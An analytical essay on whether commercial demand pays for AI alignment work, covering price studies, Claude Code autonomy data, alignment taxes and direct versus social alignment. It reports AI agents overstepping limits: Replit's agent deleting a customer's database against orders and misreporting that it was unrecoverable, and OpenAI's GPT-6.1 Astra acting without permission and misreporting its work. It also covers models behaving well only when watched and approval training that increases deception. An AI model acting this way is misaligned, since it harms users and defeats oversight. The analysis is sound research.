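Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model on the same day, so no host could win customers by offering a cleverer or more obedient model. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host charging 10% less than another would handle about 12% more tokens. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes the remaining choice, among hosts that support the request, as one between cost, delay, speed and the risk of failure.

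OpenRouter's software makes some of these choices automatically and favours cheaper hosts, so the estimate partly reflects the software's rules. Even so, the contrast suggests that professional buyers care about price when they regard two products as equivalent. Those who paid more for Claude must have seen some difference that they thought was worth the money, though price data alone can't identify it.

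### Can a study separate obedience from ability?

None of these demand studies separates instruction-following from ability. Demirer and colleagues come closest to having the necessary data, but one of the eight benchmarks in their ability score is IFBench, a test of instruction-following. A model that improved only at following instructions would therefore get a higher ability score.

Researchers could take IFBench out of the index and enter it separately in a regression, an equation fitted to the data:

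log(tokens) = a · obedience + b · ability + c · log(price) + other features

Here a would measure how much more developers use a model that follows instructions better, when its ability and price stay the same. The difficulty is that obedience and ability tend to rise together, so the data contain few models that are high on one and low on the other. If their correlation is r, the variance of each estimate grows by this factor:

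1 / (1 − r²)

In Fu and colleagues' sample of 23 models, the correlation between solving maths problems and meeting every limit in the prompt was 0.84. If the same held for models on OpenRouter, the variance of the estimated effect of obedience would be about 3.4 times what it would be if obedience and ability were unrelated. The 152 models in Demirer and colleagues' analysis of prices would then give about as precise an estimate as 45 models with no such correlation. That might still be enough to detect a large effect, but not to prove causation, because a famous brand or a good coding tool can also raise a model's sales.

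A better approach is to look for products in which the weaker model is more obedient. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each request, found some candidates. It tested how well models make tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate another program. On one set of tasks, GPT-5-nano got 87.0% right and GPT-5-mini 83.9%, although mini cost 4.2 times as much. The researchers observed that nano followed the instructions for tool calls more directly, while mini paraphrased the details or added explanations.

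GPT-5.4 showed a similar problem, writing long chains of reasoning that occasionally corrupted its commands. When a program requires a date in a fixed format, even a helpful explanation of the date is an error. GPT-5.3-chat scored one point higher than GPT-5.4 at 58% of the cost.

These are benchmark scores, not purchases, and a one-point gap could be chance. The researchers offered their explanation as an observation and did not test it separately. A study of demand could still use the pairs. If firms that mainly need tool calls choose nano, while firms with harder problems choose mini, buyers are distinguishing obedience from general ability. The study would have to allow for nano's lower price, which is another reason to choose it.

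Only a seller could run the cleanest test, which would randomly assign customers to two versions of one model at the same price. The seller could give one version extra training in following instructions and the other an equal amount of general training, then check that both solve the same share of problems. Some months later, it could compare how much customers were spending on each. If 40% of customers normally stay for five months, the seller would need roughly 4,300 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43% at the usual significance level. Large AI companies have enough customers for this and already run A/B tests.

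### How much buyers leave to an agent

Firms increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, instead of answering one question. The amount of freedom buyers give an agent is another sign of what they value. They need confidence in its ability before assigning it a long task, and also in its obedience before letting it work unsupervised.

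Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, distinguishes delegating a task to the model from collaborating with it. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of business use through the API was delegation, compared with about half of conversations in Claude's own app. The share of app conversations in which people handed over a complete task with little further discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months, but by November 2025 collaboration was again slightly more common than delegation in the app.

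API use leans towards delegation partly because programs send many of the requests, with no person there to collaborate. This makes both instruction-following and accuracy more valuable, because a mistake goes straight into the finished product whether the model ignored a limit or got something wrong. The Index therefore shows that businesses trust models with whole tasks, but not whether that trust comes from instruction-following or accuracy.

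Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, is more informative because it recorded when people approved or interrupted the agent's work. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stretch was 45 seconds.

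These stretches lengthened smoothly. If ability were all that held people back, they should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic took the smooth rise as a sign that trust was building slowly, and concluded that the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle" (reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and part of the change may just reflect the time people needed to find the setting that turned this off.

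Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users stepped in when something seemed unusual. They appear to have switched from checking every action to watching for the ones that mattered, which only works if the agent responds when they redirect it. But people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

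By 2026 Anthropic was selling reduced supervision as a feature. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting that lets the agent work for longer without stopping for permission. Anthropic reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. But these customers chose to use auto mode, and busy teams may be more likely to choose it. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

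Anthropic argued for the change partly because people approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, so their approval may have become a habit. Even with 97% approval, small error rates add up over a long task. If each request independently had a 3% chance of rejection, a task with 50 requests would have a 78% chance of at least one rejection. Real rejections probably cluster in a few troubled sessions, which makes the true chance lower. Still, a buyer who wants to leave an agent alone for hours needs it to respect limits far more reliably than a buyer who checks each step does.

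### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for making software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The customer, Jason Lemkin, is an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, and he was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

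Both faults directly harmed the paying customer. Lemkin complained publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised him a refund. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from the ones their live products depend on. It also worked on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without it changing their code.

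These changes mostly limited the damage an agent could do, and did not depend on making the model more obedient. They are a sensible way to protect customers, and are cheaper and easier to verify than retraining a model. A firm's demand for obedience can therefore lead to spending on barriers, backups and permissions, with little going to alignment work on the model itself.

The available evidence suggests most of Replit's customers stayed. The company reported annualised revenue of about $100 million in June 2025 and $150 million in September, when it also raised $250 million from investors. Lemkin, who had said he would never trust Replit again, kept building software with it. The revenue figures are Replit's own and don't show how many customers were disappointed, how many left, or how many more might have joined.

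The incident was serious enough to make Replit change the product, but it apparently didn't stop the business from growing. Buyers may have valued the agent's abilities more than they feared the damage it might do. Or they may have accepted Replit's repairs as adequate, in which case they were rewarding obedience. Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because Replit fixed the fault before most customers had to decide whether to leave.

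### The model OpenAI did not sell

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

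The model was an improvement by the usual commercial standards. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, describes it as better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. It was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside services when this might have been unsafe.

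Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up too easily at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Training a model to persist can make it more useful, but only up to the point where it should stop. If an agent updating a firm's price list lacks access to one of the files, a lazy agent would abandon the job and an overreaching one would look for another way in. The firm wants an agent that finishes every page it can, asks about the file, and reports accurately what remains.

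This case separated ability from obedience more clearly than any of the demand studies did, and OpenAI gave up the more capable product. That does not show that buyers would have done the same, because no customer had a chance to choose between GPT-6.1 Astra and its more restrained predecessor. The decision shows what OpenAI thought it should sell, and the company's reasons may have included fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity as well as concern for safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said people want to know that AI is being developed safely, which is compatible with any of these reasons.

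The faults would have hurt paying customers as well as outsiders. An agent that misreports its work leaves the buyer with errors nobody is looking for, and one that exceeds its permissions may expose the buyer's data. Withholding such a model is therefore consistent with the narrow claim. Only a model that obeyed its operators perfectly but harmed other people would test whether OpenAI would also withhold a model for the sake of social alignment.

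The timing made the decision worse for OpenAI's business. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, while competing with Anthropic for those developers. But it still had a new flagship to offer, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, as Mediafax notes in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra and apparently had not set one by the first week of October. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

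### Did buyers punish the failures?

OpenAI's reported revenue rose in the same months that it disclosed several incidents involving its agents. The Business Times reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios reported annual recurring revenue of about $70 billion on 29 September. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the Axios figure.

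Taken at face value, the two figures imply that OpenAI's revenue grew by up to 75% in less than seven weeks, which is hard to believe for a company of that size. "Annualised" and "recurring" revenue may count different things. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while recurring revenue can include contracts whose payments have only just begun. The two figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast OpenAI grew, though there is no sign in either that customers were leaving.

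The incidents were also a weak test of customers' loyalty. The models involved were not the products that most customers were paying for, so a firm whose own assistant worked well had little immediate reason to cancel. Rai reported that one incident involved an experimental model that had accessed an Australian health system's database. In another, on 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint reports that OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised an alert, and later suspended other training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models.

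If buyers cared strongly about harm to outsiders, some might have left anyway. No loss is visible, which is mild evidence for the narrow claim, but a few weeks is too short to judge. Firms on annual contracts can't leave at once, and replacing a model that runs inside a product takes time. Buyers may also have reacted in ways that don't affect revenue, such as giving agents fewer permissions. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September also gave customers a reason to spend more.

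Replit responded within days of a customer's complaint. OpenAI acted before GPT-6.1 Astra reached any customer, and it paused work on its most powerful models without any public sign that buyers had demanded it. A measurable loss of sales did not force either change, though fear of losing customers may have mattered. To find out, researchers would need to compare renewal rates for firms whose own agents had exceeded their permissions with those for similar firms whose agents had not. Sellers have those records but seldom publish them.

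## Which alignment work would companies pay for anyway?

The faults that Replit repaired, and those that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, would have hurt paying customers. A company has its own reasons to fix such faults, but much less reason to spend money protecting people who never buy from it. Economists have a standard explanation for this difference.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply that account to AI. They call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others, and socially aligned if it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference comes from externalities, effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

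They illustrate this with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data because he wants fair decisions. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system that succeeds in keeping people on a social network but also increases political polarisation, which he discovers and ignores. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, the system wouldn't have been directly aligned either, so the gap between the two kinds of alignment is smaller when operators care about other people.

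Korinek and Balwit write that operators want direct alignment for their own sake, while social alignment "may be an afterthought". Their paper treats the builder and the operator of a system as one party, but with an AI assistant these are usually different. The laboratory profits from direct alignment because customers will pay for a model that does what they want, but nobody pays it to protect third parties, such as diners who read fake reviews.

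Social alignment does not require a company to avoid all harm to others. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival harms the rival, but most societies allow this because consumers benefit from competition. People also disagree about many cases, so Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect the choices on which there is broad agreement.

### When markets and courts are enough

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines why many industries sell reasonably safe products without anyone being especially altruistic, and whether the same would be true of AI. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that expects to stay in business also has to think about its reputation, lawsuits and the risk of new regulation. These pressures probably explain why drug companies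 don't routinely cut safety testing to reach the market sooner.

All three worked at OpenAI, and they expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers and regulators can't inspect a neural network for safety, and even its developers can't fully explain its decisions. Many of the people at risk are not customers. If a court buys a biased program for assessing defendants before trial, the bias harms the defendants. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that it is hard to hold any one company responsible.

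Liability also gives a company much less reason to prevent harm when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the company can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It would lose money by spending $5 million to remove the risk, although society would gain $45 million.

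Competition can make this worse. A company that tests less can release sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to test less too. They may all end up with riskier products than they wanted, with their relative positions little changed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that this depends on being first giving a company an advantage, which it may not, since later entrants can learn from the leader. They also assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this.

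### A condition for funding

We can put these arguments into two inequalities. A company that cares only about profit has a reason to fund an alignment measure if:

R + L > C + A

R is the revenue the measure adds, and L is the liability it avoids, such as damages, fines and refunds. C is its cost, including the cost of any delay, and A is what the company loses if the measure makes the model less able. Society has a reason to want the measure if:

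U + H > C + A

U is the measure's value to users, whether or not they pay more for it, and H is the harm it prevents to everyone else. For simplicity, A is the same in both conditions.

Here are invented annual figures for two measures. One stops a coding assistant from making edits the user did not request, and the other makes an assistant refuse to write fake reviews.

| | Stopping unrequested edits | Refusing fake reviews |
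|---|---|---|
| Added revenue (R) | $6m | $0 |
| Avoided liability (L) | $0.5m | $1m |
| Cost (C) | $2m | $2m |
| Lost ability (A) | $1m | $1m |
| Value to users (U) | $10m | $0 |
| Harm prevented to others (H) | $0 | $20m |
| Company's net gain | $3.5m | −$2m |
| Society's net gain | $7m | $17m |

The company would stop the unrequested edits without encouragement. It would keep writing fake reviews, although refusing to write them would be worth more than twice as much to society as stopping the edits.

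The $1 million of avoided liability is based on the assumption that the company expects to pay for 5% of the $20 million of harm the reviews cause. Refusing costs the company $3 million, so it would become profitable if that share rose above 15%. Courts could raise the share, or a government could tax the harm or ban the practice. Korinek and Balwit discuss all of these remedies. Customers could also make refusing profitable by leaving companies whose products they consider unethical.

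A measure can meet the company's condition and still go unfunded because researchers have limited time. If the same team could earn the company more by making the model faster, fixing the unrequested edits would have to wait.

### The case that alignment pays

Optimists think companies would pay for a good deal of alignment work anyway, as they would for stopping unrequested edits. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI's Jan Leike divided the burdens of alignment work into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability (A in the funding condition). A development tax is the money spent on researchers, labelers and computing. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a company can release the model.

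Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to recover the lost ability. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3 times as much computing, so the tax is 30%. (Leike had written 40%, an error that a reader pointed out under the LessWrong copy of Leike's post.)

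Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions also interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though he noted they differed in other ways too.

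For InstructGPT, he thought the alignment tax was well below zero for most uses, because customers found base models hard to direct. Where the tax is negative, a company that only wants to make money should align its model anyway.

Some optimists look for "alignment windfalls", measures that should help align much more powerful future systems and also raise a company's profits within three to twelve months. RLHF is the usual example. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, presents its own product as another. The product splits research tasks into small steps that people can check, instead of relying on one large model to produce the whole answer. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the results, so they have a reason to pay for a process they can inspect. The same approach might make more powerful systems easier to supervise, although Elicit has a commercial interest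 in thinking so.

Companies may have overlooked some profitable alignment methods. Start-ups tend to plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds such a method may keep it secret. Research that finds and publicises these methods could therefore change what companies do without any new law.

Recent arguments for safety products are mostly about agents. A firm won't want to give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might leak data or fake a passing test, so a company that can make agents reliable and easy to monitor should sell more of them. The profits would attract investors and researchers to safety work. Critics reply that a company could usually earn more by making its models cheaper, more capable or more engaging. Optimists answer that companies have already put far more effort into performance and cost, which leaves more easy gains in alignment. They add that an engaging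 personality matters little in software that automates office work.

Research done for profit can also be useful for safety. A commenter on the optimistic essay *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* observed that a technique invented for either purpose could serve the other. For instance, methods for keeping an agent's written reasoning on task might take very little work to reuse for alignment.

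### Profitable work and necessary work

Sceptics accept that some alignment work pays, but doubt that it will solve the problems they worry about most. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano warned against tying alignment too closely to companies' product decisions. He listed "not doubling down on lies" and "not murdering everyone" among alignment's uses, and thought these should be extremely uncontroversial. He feared that companies would instead become known for using alignment to make very cautious, inoffensive assistants, and that people frustrated with those assistants would turn against alignment as a whole.

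Christiano saw value in working on current systems because they let researchers test alignment techniques before the stakes rise. He was particularly interested in training models to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people could no longer check what the models told them. This is a problem for the optimists, because customers reward honesty mainly where they can check it, so the commercial incentive would weaken just as honesty became more important.

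Others think Christiano separated the two kinds of work too sharply. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*, Casper agreed with him about the risk of a backlash but rejected the general idea that existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival, is unrelated to today's applications.

A negative alignment tax may not last. Leike himself expected in his essay that more capable models would eventually need different alignment techniques, because people would struggle to evaluate the models' work. We therefore can't infer from InstructGPT's success how large the tax will be for a model whose answers no labeler can judge.

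*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that some work may help with one kind of alignment while harming another. InstructGPT's training is a possible example, since it made the model better both at being polite and at producing offensive text on request. Both changes improved direct alignment, but only the greater politeness improved social alignment.

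Charities and governments also have less reason to pay for a measure if it is profitable. A company would probably have funded the work itself, so a grant mostly saves the company money. This objection is weaker when the benefits spread to competitors. Suppose a technique costs $5 million to develop and would earn each of ten companies $3 million, and that none of them can keep it secret. No company would fund it alone, although together they would gain $30 million. A grant could then pay for useful research that would otherwise not be done.

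Outside money could also help with measures that narrowly fail the company's test. According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano distinguishes between getting companies to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it. In the fake-review example, refusing saves the company $1 million in liability but costs it $3 million, including the lost ability. If researchers could cut that $3 million to less than $1 million, the company would adopt refusals with no change in the law.

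### Failures that buyers never see

Customers can't easily reward a company for preventing failures that hardly ever happen. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing a serious failure for any given customer. If 1,000 customers use it and share their results, there is still about a 90% chance that none of them will see a failure in a year. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 95%, so a buyer would have almost no way to tell which model is safer.

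Insurers and large buyers could pool records from many more customers, which would help with rare, independent failures. Pooling would not help much if the main danger were one very large failure affecting everyone at once, because there would be no earlier failures to count.

The company might know about the difference from its own tests, but it would have to convince buyers that those tests were meaningful. Otherwise a rival could skip the work and make the same claim.

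### Training models to win customers

Besides invisible benefits, the optimists face a second problem, which is that competition might make models actively worse. El and Zou (2025) tried to test this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each of the three tasks used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

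For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

GPT-4o then checked the new messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms. These are some of the results for text feedback:

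| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
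| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, counting two harms that the table leaves out (populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour). The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell while engagement rose. The increases happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material that didn't appear in the product description. In another, it changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

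The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training Llama with the simpler method and the deception figure from training it with text feedback. With the simpler method, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The sales figure is also a gain in percentage points over an even split of the audience's choices, not a measured increase in sales.

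Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. With text feedback, about three more of Llama's sales pitches in every thousand contained misrepresentation. Even if each of those pitches won a sale it would otherwise have lost, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the win rate rose. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of milder exaggeration, most of the gain came from something else, such as better writing. For Qwen on social media, the extra disinformation could explain at most about two fifths of the gain.

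So the experiment is better evidence that training for approval lets deception increase than that customers reward deception. This matters for the funding condition because, if deception contributes little to sales, a company could remove it without losing much revenue, and even a modest risk of liability might persuade it to. As El and Zou note, US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and the silicone claim could well be illegal. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it can't show how much of the increase came from competition and how much from further training of any kind.

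In El and Zou's study, people also preferred product descriptions by the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they only said which description made them more likely to buy, and nobody received a product. A real customer who found that the case was not silicone might return it and avoid the seller in future. Voters and social media readers have fewer chances to find out that a message misled them, so the market is least likely to correct disinformation in the two tasks where it was most common.

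### Who notices the benefit?

Whether companies will pay for a type of alignment work depends largely on who can see that it worked. The table sorts five types on this basis. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Tests for hidden aims check whether a model behaves well only when it appears to be observed.

| Type of work | Who notices the benefit | Company's main reason to pay |
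|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | The user, almost immediately | Sales |
| Truthfulness | The user, if the answer is easy to check | Sales, reputation and liability |
| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly people outside the sale, if anyone | Reputation, liability and law |
| Interpretability | Developers and auditors | Finding faults, or selling the tools |
| Tests for hidden aims | The company's testers | Avoiding a disaster |

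A conspicuous mistake can make even people who don't use a product care whether it is truthful. Alphabet, Google's parent, briefly lost about $100 billion in market value after adverts for its AI launch contained a factual error. Investors may have been reacting to more than the error, but the loss gave Alphabet good reason to check later adverts. Similarly, OpenAI responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update only once the flattery was obvious.

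Interpretability could pay if it helps developers find faults that customers would otherwise complain about. A company could also sell interpretability tools to firms that need to explain their models' decisions. But buyers may struggle to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, so tools that only appear to work might sell nearly as well.

The optimists have the most trouble arguing that sales alone would lead companies to fund tests for hidden aims. They can explain some of these tests, because milder forms of the problem already hurt customers. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product, and a company will pay for tests that catch it. The worrying case is a model that does excellent work for years and causes serious harm only when it has the opportunity. It would satisfy every customer until then, and the damage might be far more than its maker could pay for.

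### What laboratories have funded

There is little public evidence of how much laboratories spend on each type of alignment work. One of the few figures is from Leike's essay, which gives his "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. The training needed little computing, so most of the money presumably went to staff, labelers and new software. Leike also reported that the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, and that OpenAI could later use the existing data and code to produce a good model within three months.

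Making models follow instructions took a substantial investment, but customers noticed the result and preferred it, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same investment. Leike thought most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so getting a model ten times larger to follow instructions would take a similar amount of work. This makes the investment more attractive as models become more expensive to build.

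Companies have also paid for work with a less obvious return. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield noted in 2019 that AI companies increasingly had teams for safe and ethical development, well before there was a mass market for assistants. The companies may have funded these teams because their staff were concerned, or because they hoped to avoid later regulation. Microsoft even called for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. A company can have a commercial reason to ask for such a rule, because if it binds every company, rivals can't gain an advantage by doing less.

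Companies may also spend heavily on aligning models they use themselves. Leike argued that a company using AI to do alignment research can tolerate a performance tax that would drive customers away. If this research would normally cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a large company might be able to afford. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep up with the models it is meant to make safe.

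A breakdown of laboratories' budgets would be better evidence of their motives than these examples. If laboratories raised spending on tests for hidden aims only when customers asked for more reliable agents, the optimists would have a good case that the market was paying for these tests. If a laboratory kept up that spending while sales were falling and no law required it, profit would be a much less likely explanation.
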